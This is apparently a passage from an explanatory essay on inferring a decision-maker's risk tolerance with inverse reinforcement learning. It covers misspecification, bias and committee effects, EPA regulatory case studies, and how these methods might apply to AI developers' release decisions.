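Liu and colleagues used 11 features, including the number of pumps so far and whether earlier balloons had burst at the same size. They divided the students into a bolder half and a more cautious half. The bolder students' choices depended more on the current number of pumps, and the cautious students' choices depended more on earlier bursts. The model treats both features as part of the reward, but a student who stops where the last balloon burst is probably using that burst as evidence about the next balloon, so the inferred reward includes what the students had learned about the danger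 as well as what they wanted.

Each student played 30 balloons and so made hundreds of decisions to pump or stop. Liu and colleagues still judged this too little data to fit a separate model to each person.

### Waiting for an informative moment

The number of decisions matters less if the analyst can choose revealing ones. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that many observations added nothing to the estimate of a person's risk envelope, because earlier ones had already ruled out the same possibilities. They wrote a program that favours events likely to provoke an unfamiliar kind of reaction. In simulations with six randomly generated decision-makers, the estimates improved faster and varied less between runs.

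They also analysed a driving task like Singh and colleagues' game. For one bold participant, the envelope depended most on a single period of about four seconds, when the driver kept up a high speed while closing rapidly on the car ahead. This only made sense if the driver thought the other car was unlikely to brake.

Outsiders cannot arrange such moments for an AI company, but they can look for them, such as a borderline test result shortly before a planned launch.

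### Applying IRL to a developer's releases

An analyst might know everything about the small release process except whether the developer's tolerance is 5% or 2%. If it is 5%, the analyst would need about five projects on average to establish this with odds of 20 to 1. A leading developer might complete that many in a year or two. The balloon task needed far more data because it had 11 unknown weights instead of one, and a real developer's goals are at least as complicated. A real analyst would also have to estimate the cost of delay, the accuracy of the tests and the choice precision from the same few projects.

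Outsiders also can't see some of the states. Suppose the developer tests a model privately and releases it after it passes. An analyst who knows about the test gives a 28% probability to a tolerance of 10%. An analyst who doesn't know about it will think the developer believed the risk was 4% when it released the model, and will give that tolerance a 70% probability.

Cancelled projects are often invisible too. In the example, a developer with a tolerance of 2% cancels 44% of its projects and one with a tolerance of 10% cancels 12%, but both have public records that show only releases. After one tested release, an analyst who allows for the missing projects would put the probability of the 2% tolerance at 43% rather than 33%.

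IRL also usually assumes that goals stay the same while the analyst collects data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people reassess risk as they gain experience, and noticed that participants changed their driving style between sessions. A company's goals can change faster, as staff leave, competitors catch up or investors expect more revenue. Suppose a developer has a tolerance of 2% for half of its projects and 10% for the rest. The average risk it accepts is 1.4% per project, so maximum-entropy IRL would estimate a steady tolerance of about 5%, even though the developer never had that tolerance.

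With so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. Two analysts might consider the same three tolerances, but one starts 90% sure that the developer's tolerance is 2%, and the other starts 90% sure that it is 10%. After seeing the developer test a model, pass it and release it, the first is still 90% sure and the second is 88% sure. After ten identical projects, the first is 82% sure and the second 42%. Both could publish their result as an estimate from the developer's behaviour. Analysts who use Bayesian IRL should therefore report how the answer changes with the prior, or give a range as Kim and colleagues do.

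Predicting a developer's next decision is easier than inferring the goals behind it. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same situation keeps recurring, an observer can copy the earlier behaviour without knowing those goals. They also prove that, even when the tasks vary, a suitable algorithm will make only a limited number of serious mistakes. Someone who has watched a developer test, pass and release ten models can make a good guess about what it will do with the eleventh, whether the developer's risk tolerance is 2% or 10%. But those ten releases would be little help in predicting what the developer would do if the eleventh model failed its test.

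## When decision-makers do not choose approximately optimally

The soft-optimal formula allows only for random mistakes. It assumes that decision-makers still pick the best option more often than any other, and that they make fewer errors when more is at stake. Choices that fit these assumptions are approximately optimal.

Random errors average out over many decisions, but errors that all point the same way do not. If a developer tends to underestimate danger, a longer record will only make the analyst more confident of the wrong tolerance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites evidence that data from real people differ observably from data generated with the standard models of behaviour.

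### Optimism and small probabilities

Overconfidence affects people in a highly systematic way, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go better than they do, also affects people this way.

The American space shuttle shows how large the effect on an inferred tolerance can be. After the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. An observer who relied on the engineers' figure would conclude that the managers accepted a 1 in 100 risk of killing the crew. If the managers believed their own figure, their tolerance could have been a thousand times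 lower.

Optimism is harder to correct for when it grows with the benefits. Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% risk for both a minor model and its flagship, which would bring larger benefits but also do more harm if it went wrong. Staff estimate the risk of each at 8%. The executives accept this estimate for the minor model and hold it back, but they persuade themselves that the flagship's risk is only 4% and release it. An analyst who has the staff's estimates will wrongly conclude that the developer tolerates more risk when it has more to gain. Costly safeguards can also tempt developers to underestimate risk, as Anthropic acknowledged about its older rules.

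Some decision-makers know the probability but give it the wrong weight. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people who read a description of a gamble treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%, and a 0.1% chance as if it were about 0.8%. A developer who weighted probabilities this way would refuse any risk above about 1%, even if its stakes implied a tolerance of 4%.

People who learn the odds from experience often do the reverse and neglect rare events, because most of them have never seen one. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, cite this difference between described and experienced odds as a reason to prefer observed decisions to hypothetical questions. A release committee reads estimates of catastrophic risk but also remembers many launches without a catastrophe, so an analyst can't tell in advance whether it will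 give the risk too much weight or too little.

### Options nobody considered

In the earlier example of a developer that could release, test or cancel, testing was the best choice at a believed risk of 4%. But a developer can only choose among options it has thought of. Suppose it considers only releasing and cancelling. With a tolerance of 5% and the same choice precision as before, it will release about seven in ten such models without further testing and cancel the rest.

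The table shows what an analyst would conclude from ten projects with this record, starting with equal probabilities for the three tolerances.

| Tolerance | If the analyst assumes that the developer considered testing | If the analyst knows that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 12% |
| 5% | 2% | 88% |
| 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first analyst is almost certain that the developer's risk tolerance is twice its true value. This analyst thinks the developer turned down a cheap and useful test seven times, which only a very risk-tolerant developer would do.

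Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and found that some errors about the available options greatly harm the inference, while others do no harm on average. In the release example, it matters little if the analyst leaves out an option that the developer would almost never take, but it matters a lot if the analyst includes a good option that the developer never thought of.

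### Habits and deadlines

Organisations often repeat earlier decisions without reconsidering them. For example, an agency that renews permits automatically may renew fifty without anyone weighing the risk again. The soft-optimal formula counts these as fifty separate decisions, each with its own random error, although they provide no more evidence of the agency's risk tolerance than the original decision to make renewal automatic.

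Errors that share a cause can severely distort an estimate. For the developer with a tolerance of 5%, an intercept of 2 and a slope of −40, the formula gives a 12% chance of releasing a model with a believed risk of 10%. If such decisions were independent, the chance of five releases in a row would be about 1 in 40,000, so an analyst would abandon the 5% figure. But if one bad habit produced all five, the analyst has counted a single error five times. Officials who favour the status quo, as politicians tended to in experiments, would also repeat an error with a single cause.

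Deadlines can be a good reason to accept more risk, but they can also reduce the quality of the decision. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved just before its legal deadlines had more safety problems later, although agency staff disputed some of the data. If reviewers were rushing, those approvals are weak evidence of how much risk the agency would accept after a proper review.

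Deadlines also undermine the assumption that people make fewer errors when the stakes are higher. A company's most important model is likely to have the most publicized launch date, the most impatient investors and the least time to re-examine a worrying test result.

### Committees that disagree

The methods described so far treat a company or agency as one person with one belief and one risk tolerance. But on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold, and their managers overruled them. The launch is evidence of how much risk the managers would accept, but not of how much the engineers would have accepted.

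A vote can mislead an observer even if every member follows the release rule perfectly:

| Member | Believed risk | Tolerance | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1% | Hold back |
| Ben | 10% | 8% | Hold back |
| Carla | 2% | 5% | Release |

The committee holds the model back by two votes to one. The members' median tolerance is 5%, but an analyst who had asked them for their probabilities, as Manski recommends, might take the median probability of 2% and conclude that the committee tolerates less than 2%. Ana voted no because she is cautious, and Ben because he is pessimistic. The analyst can see this only by pairing each member's probability with their vote.

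A committee's apparent risk tolerance also depends on its voting rule. If three members agree on the size of the risk but have tolerances of 1%, 5% and 20%, the committee acts as if its tolerance were 5% under majority rule and 1% if each member has a veto. A company that gives its safety officer a veto may therefore look more cautious even though nobody has changed their mind.

With three options, the majority's preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose Ana now thinks the risk is tiny, so she prefers releasing to testing and testing to cancelling. Ben trusts the test and prefers testing to cancelling and cancelling to releasing. Carla thinks the risk is a little too high and the test is worthless, so she prefers cancelling to releasing and releasing to paying for the test. Then one majority prefers releasing to testing, another prefers testing to cancelling, and a third prefers cancelling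 to releasing.

No reward function can produce a circular ranking like this. If the committee votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, any of the three can win, depending on which pair the chair puts to a vote first. An analyst who saw the committee release one model and cancel an identical one would attribute the difference to random error, when the order of the votes caused it. Reported disputes inside AI companies suggest that such disagreements occur in practice.

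### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an analyst cannot discover a decision-maker's biases without further assumptions, however much data the analyst collects. They imagine an analyst who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The analyst wants to split this behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases.

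The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

Suppose a developer releases every model whose risk its staff put below 5%, and no others. At least four explanations fit this perfectly:

| Planner | What the developer wants |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | A safe release is worth 1 and a harmful one costs 19, so the tolerance is 5% |
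| Always picks the worst option | The reverse: it would like the harm and dislikes the benefit |
| Follows a 5% rule regardless of what it wants | Anything, or nothing at all |
| Picks the best option but treats every risk as a tenth of the staff's figure | A safe release is worth 1 and a harmful one costs 199, so the tolerance is 0.5% |

The second explanation is absurd, but the first and the last are both realistic, and they differ by a factor of ten. A risky release may come from a developer with a high risk tolerance and a sound process, or from one with a low tolerance and a biased process. Only the developer with the biased process would respond to better risk estimates.

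Choosing a compromise does not solve the analyst's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one. Whatever someone does on behalf of a person whose reward they do not know, the regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under at least one possible reward.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

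Scientists face a similar problem when several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

They first argue that no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it explains, because applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour with only a few extra symbols. But a planner that ignores its input, paired with a reward of zero, takes little more to describe than the behaviour itself. This empty explanation is about as simple as any explanation can be.

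The same is true of a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, if the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually did and 0 for everything else. The reversed explanation is hard to eliminate as well. Given the true planner and reward, two minus signs are enough to turn them into a perverse planner with the opposite reward, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language that gives any chosen explanation a very short name.)

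A realistic explanation also has to include how biased the person is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to cover how strong this effect is, who is prone to it, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably more complex than the empty ones.

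The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Behaviour is complex, so its true explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe it. Physicists find the real laws of nature even though one could also describe the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that lists everything that happens. But physicists can test their laws by predicting new events, whereas all of the explanations in the table predict the same decisions, so no further decision can tell them apart. The result about reversed rewards does not depend on the conjecture.

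The published NIPS reviews of the paper (2018) were divided. One reviewer complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on humans. Another thought the basic theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and the real contribution was the result about simplicity.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree about each other's motives. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An analyst of AI companies needs such assumptions too and should state them. Few people would dispute the assumption that developers do not want a catastrophe, and it is enough to rule out the reversed explanation.

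Other assumptions are more controversial. If executives never read a report on biological risks, an analyst could treat this as a mistake, which would leave their risk tolerance unknown, or as a sign that they did not care about the risks. People even disagree about what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais gambles, in which participants disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

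The right assumptions also depend on the purpose. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between attributing goals to people to predict what they will do and attributing goals to them to satisfy those goals. Someone who only wants to predict a developer's next release can treat a consistent bias as if it were a preference, but a regulator deciding between a fine and better risk information needs to know whether the developer accepts the risk or misjudges it.

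Records of how a decision-maker reasoned can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. If she wants the money, she should call because her cards will probably win. But she might instead be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she should also call if she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two goals are opposites, yet the call is consistent with both. Knowing whether she had been calculating the odds or watching Bob's face would help tell them apart.

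The minutes of a release meeting are the nearest equivalent for a company. If they show that a committee discussed a 4% risk and voted to accept it, the committee is much less likely to have thought the risk was 0.4%. This assumes that the minutes describe the real reasons.

### Which errors are harmless

Every model of a decision-maker is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much each kind of error distorts the result. Skalse and Abate (2022) work this out for the standard models used in IRL. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error. If the analyst only wants to know the decision-maker's best course of action in the situation observed, the soft-optimal model gives the right answer as long as the decision-maker takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes.

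If the analyst wants the full ranking of all courses of action, the only harmless error is a wrong value for the choice precision. Inferring risk tolerance requires this more detailed information. Suppose a developer has a tolerance of 5% and picks the better option 70% of the time, however much is at stake. The analyst sees it release 70% of models with a believed risk of 2% and 30% of models with a believed risk of 20%. The soft-optimal formula correctly shows that releasing is better at 2% and holding back is better at 20%, but it puts the tolerance at 11%, halfway between the two risks.

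The 2022 paper also found that the standard models go wrong if the analyst has the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities of moving between states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that even small errors of this kind can have large effects, which the 2022 paper had left open. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action identically. However small the error in the discount factor or the probabilities, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

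Suppose a company receives a bonus of 950 for becoming the market leader and pays a charge of 1,000 a year later. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the charge is worth 950 today, so the two cancel out. An analyst who assumes this factor can't tell from the company's behaviour whether they are part of its reward. If the true factor is 0.94, the charge is worth 940 today, and the inferred reward may contain a motive worth 10 that the company does not have. In the release example, that is ten times the benefit of a safe release. Larger bonuses and charges would make the false motive arbitrarily large.

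Skalse and Abate also proved that the soft-optimal model gives no useful guarantee if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from the true behaviour. This matters because an analyst sees only a few of a developer's decisions, never the exact frequencies with which the developer would choose each action.

These are worst cases, and they arise because the analyst allows almost any reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of them, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. In the release example, the loss L is the only unknown. Suppose the analyst sees at what risk the developer switches from releasing to testing, but thinks the safety test catches 80% of dangerous models when it catches 75%. The estimated tolerance will then be 5.3% instead of 5%. A simple model is therefore often safer than a flexible one, but it can't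 represent motives that the analyst left out.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. They too found that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. But under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model would reliably improve the inference. They tested this with simulated and human data.

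Skalse and Abate object that the assumptions are too strong. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false. Another, strong log-concavity, means roughly that the fit gets worse quickly in every direction away from the best answer. Neither assumption holds for the earlier developer that put the risk of every model at 2%, because very different tolerances fit its record equally well. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical difference between two rewards. A reward of 0.001 for a safe release is very close to a reward of −0.001, but the two lead to opposite decisions.

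### Measuring the bias

An analyst who could watch the decision-maker in cases where the goal was already known could infer the planner from any departures from the best choice. For example, a regulator could run an exercise in which a release committee gains 1 point for a safe release and loses 19 for a harmful one. The committee should release at any risk below 5%. If it releases at risks of up to 10% instead, it is acting as if risks were half their stated size. An analyst who later saw the same committee accept risks of up to 8% for a real model could correct the estimated tolerance to about 4%.

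Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to automate this by training a neural network to imitate the planner. One version used tasks with known rewards, and another started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but errors from the network's approximate planning outweighed this gain.

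An exercise also has to resemble the real decision. A committee that knows it is playing a game may respond to the stakes differently than it would to real ones, as participants did in Holt and Laury's hypothetical gambles. It may also lack the optimism or haste that affects it before a real launch.

When an analyst does know the bias, an irrational person can reveal more about their goals than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality* by simulating people with various systematic biases. For example, a rational developer that believes the risk is 4% will usually test, whether its tolerance is 2%, 5% or 10%. The developer that never considers testing has to release or cancel, so its choice shows which side of 4% its tolerance is probably on. With the choice precision used earlier, its first decision provides 0.52 bits of information on average, compared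 with 0.19 bits from the rational developer.

But this works only if the analyst knows about the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy made the inference much worse. In many cases, identifying the right type of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. In a driving simulation, for example, allowing for short-sightedness helped considerably even when they modelled the wrong form of it. An analyst who knows that a committee is optimistic, but not by how much, should therefore include some optimism in the model.

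### When a flawed rule still reveals the tolerance

Laidlaw and Russell found a case in which an analyst can recover a decision-maker's preferences exactly, even if the decisions are systematically worse than they could be. They studied yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a suspected heart attack. The parameter c is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed case. The best rule is to treat the patient when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If treatment corresponds to holding back a model, and a heart attack to harm, then c is B/(B + L), the risk tolerance p*.

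Obvious cases reveal nothing about c. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, and every developer would hold back a model that was certain to cause a disaster. Borderline cases are the informative ones. For a decision-maker who always follows the best rule, the number of decisions that guarantees an estimate within ε of the true value, with probability 1 − δ, is

m = ln(2/δ) / (dε),

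where d is the density of cases near the threshold. Suppose a developer's models have risks spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so d is 5. An analyst who wants the tolerance to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, needs about 74 decisions. If nine in ten models are obvious cases and only the rest are spread over this range, the number rises to about 740.

The more surprising result is that the formula for the number of decisions stays the same even when a doctor ignores some of the evidence, as long as the doctor uses the rest as well as possible and the analyst knows which evidence the doctor used. If a busy doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, for example, the analyst just has to calculate the risk from those two measurements.

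Suppose a developer looks only at whether a model passes a cybersecurity test and ignores its biological risks. The full evidence would separate the models into four equally common groups:

| Cybersecurity test | Risk on the full evidence | Average risk given the test alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0.5% or 3.5% | 2% | Release |
| Failed | 2% or 14% | 8% | Hold back |

The developer seems inconsistent to an outsider with the full evidence, because it releases models with a 3.5% risk and holds back others with a 2% risk. An outsider who knows which evidence the developer looked at can tell that its tolerance is between 2% and 8%.

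Laidlaw and Russell show that an analyst who doesn't know which evidence the decision-maker ignored can still identify the decision-maker's risk tolerance under an extra technical condition. But the number of decisions the analyst needs to observe may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error could take four times as many.

The result holds only under demanding conditions. The analyst must know how the evidence relates to the true outcome, some cases must fall near the threshold, and the decision-maker must choose the best rule that the evidence they use allows. If the rule is only close to optimal, the analyst can infer the wrong tolerance. Suppose a developer tolerates a risk of 6% but holds back every model with a risk above 4%, and only one model in fifty falls between the two. If each safe release has a benefit of 1, the developer loses only about 0.003 per model on average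 by using the wrong threshold. Yet even with an unlimited number of decisions, the analyst would infer a tolerance of 4%.

In such cases, the analyst can give only a range, as Kim and colleagues do. A range can also allow for bias. For example, a developer might release when its staff estimate the risk at 4% and hold back when they estimate it at 10%. If it may be treating risks as anything from a tenth of the staff's estimate to the full estimate, its tolerance lies between 0.4% and 10%. Narrowing this range would require evidence about the bias.

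Laidlaw and Russell's conditions are hardest to meet for catastrophes, because nobody knows how test results relate to the true probability of a catastrophe. The conditions are more realistic for filters that block dangerous requests. A filter handles many requests, some close to its threshold, and reviewers can check a sample to see which were dangerous. With access to those records, an analyst could estimate how many harmless requests a company is willing to block to stop one dangerous request.

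## What regulators' past decisions revealed in other fields

Government agencies have left much longer records of risky decisions than AI developers have. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden, who derived the logit formula from random errors, applied it to the California Division of Highways' choices among possible routes for new freeways. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) set out a method for finding a rule that the agency behaves as if it were following. Such a rule summarises the agency's record, but officials need not have had it in mind.

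Suppose an analyst fits the formula to many route choices and finds that each extra $1 million in construction costs lowers a route's score by 0.2, while each home the route would destroy lowers it by 0.01. The division then acts as if sparing a home were worth 0.01/0.2 of $1 million, or $50,000. In a second paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) used the division's real choices to test what kind of cost-benefit calculation it made, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced the routes. Other economists later used similar methods to estimate how much agencies would pay to prevent a case of cancer.

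### 245 decisions about pesticides

US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. If the agency suspects that a pesticide is dangerous, it analyses the risks and benefits, publishes a proposed decision, invites comments and then decides, for each crop, whether farmers may keep using the pesticide. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992), Cropper, Evans and colleagues studied 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals and whose reviews the EPA completed between 1975 and 1989. These pesticides had 245 uses on food crops, such as alachlor on soybeans, and the EPA cancelled 39% of these uses.

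For each use, Cropper and colleagues took the EPA's estimates of lifetime cancer risk for workers who apply the pesticide, workers who mix and load it, and consumers who eat the residues. They measured its benefit by what growers would lose in the first year after a ban. They also recorded whether the pesticide threatened human reproduction or marine life, and which interest groups had commented on the proposal.

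They then fitted a probit model, which is similar to the logit formula but assumes the errors follow Thurstone's bell curve. Higher risks to applicators made cancellation more likely, and larger benefits to growers made it less likely. An extra $1 million a year in benefits lowered the probability of cancellation by about one percentage point.

For 14 of the 19 pesticides, the EPA made the same decision on every crop. Dimethoate kept all 25 of its uses, for example, and ethylene dibromide lost all 18. If officials were judging the chemical rather than each use, the record contains far fewer than 245 independent decisions, and the standard errors understate the uncertainty in the estimates.

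### The price of a cancer case

As with p*, dividing one coefficient by another removes the choice precision. In the fullest version of the model, each extra one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk for applicators raised the score for cancellation by 0.00067, and each extra $1 million a year for growers lowered it by 0.066. An extra $1 million a year therefore offset an extra risk of 98.5 in a million, or about 1 in 10,000. The EPA's risk tolerance rose with the benefits, as it does in the release rule.

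To calculate a price per case, Cropper and colleagues assumed that each use exposed 10,000 applicators over 35-year working lives. For consumers, they assumed that the whole US population was exposed for 70 years. The table shows both calculations.

| | Applicators | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lifetime risk that $1 million a year made up for | 98.5 in a million | 5.5 in a million |
| People exposed | 10,000 | 210 million |
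| Extra cancer cases over a lifetime of exposure | About 1 | About 1,155 |
| Benefits to growers over the same period | $35 million | $70 million |
| Price per case | About $35 million | About $60,000 |

The EPA was about 18 times stricter about the risk to an individual consumer than about the risk to an individual applicator, even though each pesticide use exposed 21,000 times as many consumers as applicators. The agency seems to have paid more attention to how much danger one person faced than to how many people would become ill.

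Cropper and colleagues suggest that applicators got more protection than consumers because each applicator faced a larger risk and was easier to identify. Officials may also have disbelieved the risk estimates for consumers, which assumed that farmers treated every acre of a crop and that residues stayed at the legal maximum. For example, *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) reports that the EPA attributed 200 cancer cases a year to the use of the fungicide benomyl on macadamia nuts. If officials thought the dietary estimates were 100 times too high, they were accepting a cost of about $6 million for each case they expected to prevent.

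The $35 million figure is also very uncertain. Three versions of the model gave $32.1 million, $38.8 million and $35.5 million, with standard errors of $14.2 million, $21.2 million and $19.5 million. Each figure is a ratio of two coefficients, and in the last version the denominator was only 2.6 times its standard error, well below the 8.75 in the rule of thumb that Carson and Czajkowski cite. A calculation that allows for this gives a 95% range of roughly $7 million to $150 million, if the errors in the two coefficients are independent. The figure for consumers is even weaker, because dietary risk had a statistically significant effect in only one of the three versions.

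The assumption of 10,000 applicators matters just as much. Cropper and colleagues wrote that the real number ranged from a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 2,000 applicators, the price per case would be about $178 million.

The risk figures were also biased upwards. The EPA used the top of a 95% confidence interval for the cancer risk from each dose, and it assumed that farmers would replace a banned pesticide with something harmless. If the real risks were a tenth of the estimates, preventing one actual cancer case among applicators cost about $355 million, though officials who took the estimates at face value would have thought it cost $35 million.

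The EPA had estimated the risk to applicators for only 129 of the 245 uses, the risk to mixers for 77 and the benefits to growers for 167. Cropper and colleagues kept the incomplete cases and added a variable to mark each missing estimate. In the simplest version of the model, a missing estimate of the risk to consumers or mixers made cancellation less likely, so the EPA may have allowed some uses to continue because nobody had estimated their risks.

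### Did the EPA have fixed limits?

Some risk analysts thought that the EPA weighed costs and benefits only for moderate risks. They believed it followed "bright lines," always banning pesticides above some level of individual risk and never banning those below a much lower level. If so, its risk tolerance would have been fixed at each extreme, whatever the benefits.

Cropper and colleagues found no lower line. The EPA banned captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, in some cases despite negligible risks, because growers would lose almost nothing. The upper line was harder to test. The agency banned every use above certain levels of risk, but weighing risks against benefits would also lead it to ban the most dangerous uses. Cropper and colleagues therefore compared a model with an upper line for each of the three groups to one with none. The lines did not improve the fit enough to justify including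 them.

Van Houtven and Cropper repeated the test with slightly different variables. Their upper lines were at a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100 for applicators, 2 in 10,000 for consumers and 3 in 100,000 for mixers. The test statistic was 7.80, just below the 7.82 it had to exceed to favour the bright lines at the 5% level. We can say that the EPA weighed benefits against risks over a wide range, but the result is too close to rule out an upper limit.

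### Lobbying

According to a summary of the pesticide study that the research institute Resources for the Future published in 1991, comments from environmental groups raised the probability of cancellation by 49 percentage points. Comments from growers lowered it by 27 points, and comments from academics, who mostly seem to have supported the growers, lowered it by 19.

These figures may overstate the effect of comments. Environmental groups commented more often when the EPA had already proposed a ban, perhaps because they had been lobbying before the comment period opened. The groups may also have known of dangers that were missing from the data.

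Which groups commented depended partly on who headed the agency. Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee, had a reputation for being unsympathetic to environmentalists. No environmental group commented on any of the 75 decisions proposed during her two years in office, while half of all the growers' comments came in that period.

The price per cancer case among applicators hardly changed when Cropper and colleagues added the comments to the model. Lobbying thus appears to have made a ban more or less likely without changing the rate at which the EPA traded cancer against money. But the highest risk that the EPA would accept for a given use depended on who had commented. An analyst who left out the lobbying could have concluded that the agency had become more tolerant of risk when it had only received fewer comments.

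### Cost per life saved in other EPA programmes

Van Houtven and Cropper made similar estimates for the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos in 39 products and its limits on four cancer-causing air pollutants. The agency attempted the ban under a law that required it to balance costs and benefits, but set the pollutant limits under a law that required "an ample margin of safety" and did not allow it to consider costs.

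| Decisions | Implied price per cancer case avoided, in 1989 dollars | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | $49 million | 95% interval of $37 million to $61 million |
| Pesticides, for applicators | $52 million | Standard error of $30 million |
| Air pollutants before a 1987 court ruling | $15 million | 95% interval of $11 million to $19 million |
| Air pollutants after the ruling, where someone faced a risk above 1 in 10,000 | $217 million | 95% interval of $80 million to $353 million |

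The pesticide figure is higher than the earlier $35 million partly because of inflation and partly because Van Houtven and Cropper used a slightly different model.

The EPA's asbestos decisions illustrate random error. The agency banned asbestos in automatic transmission parts, at $500 million per cancer case avoided, but allowed it in packing, where a ban would have cost $43 million per case. No single value per case avoided is consistent with both decisions. But either ban would have cost less than $500,000 in total and prevented only a small fraction of one case, and the soft-optimal formula predicts that mistakes are most common when the stakes are this small.

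It is harder to infer an agency's attitude from the air pollution decisions, because a regulator's decisions reflect the law it works under as well as the preferences of its staff. Before 1987 the EPA acted as if it were balancing costs against lives, although the law did not allow this. Then a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could consider costs only after it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. After the ruling, costs no longer had a statistically detectable effect on its decisions about sources that exposed anyone to a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000. An analyst who compared the two periods without knowing about the ruling would conclude that the EPA had come to value preventing a cancer case nearly 15 times as highly.

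Most of these prices are far above the roughly $5 million per expected death that workers receive in extra pay for dangerous jobs. Workers choose their jobs, while people may breathe asbestos without knowing it, but Van Houtven and Cropper doubt that this difference could be worth another $44 million per case. The true gap is probably larger, because the EPA discounted the costs of the ban but counted future asbestos cancers as if they would happen immediately. If each case came ten years later, a discount rate of 3% would raise the price from $49 million to $65 million. A court overturned the ban, partly because the EPA had ignored this delay and the dangers of substitutes.

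### Were the hazardous-waste decisions rational?

All of these prices assume that the agency was roughly rational, given its risk figures. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, tested this on 130 sites in Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. For each site, the EPA chose a target for the cancer risk that would remain after the clean-up, which is about as close as a regulator comes to stating its risk tolerance.

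Viscusi and Hamilton found that political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained the clean-up targets. Regulators showed signs of anchoring (staying too close to an initial figure) and of the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). They also treated risks to possible future residents of a site like risks to current residents. Politics influenced spending per cancer case most at the least efficient clean-ups.

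*How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) found that the clean-up at the majority of 150 Superfund sites would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. People lived on only 14 of those sites, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*. Hamilton and Viscusi's results suggest that much of the EPA's apparent caution came from politics and misperception. The usual way of inferring risk tolerance would instead attribute that caution to the EPA putting an enormous value on preventing cancer.

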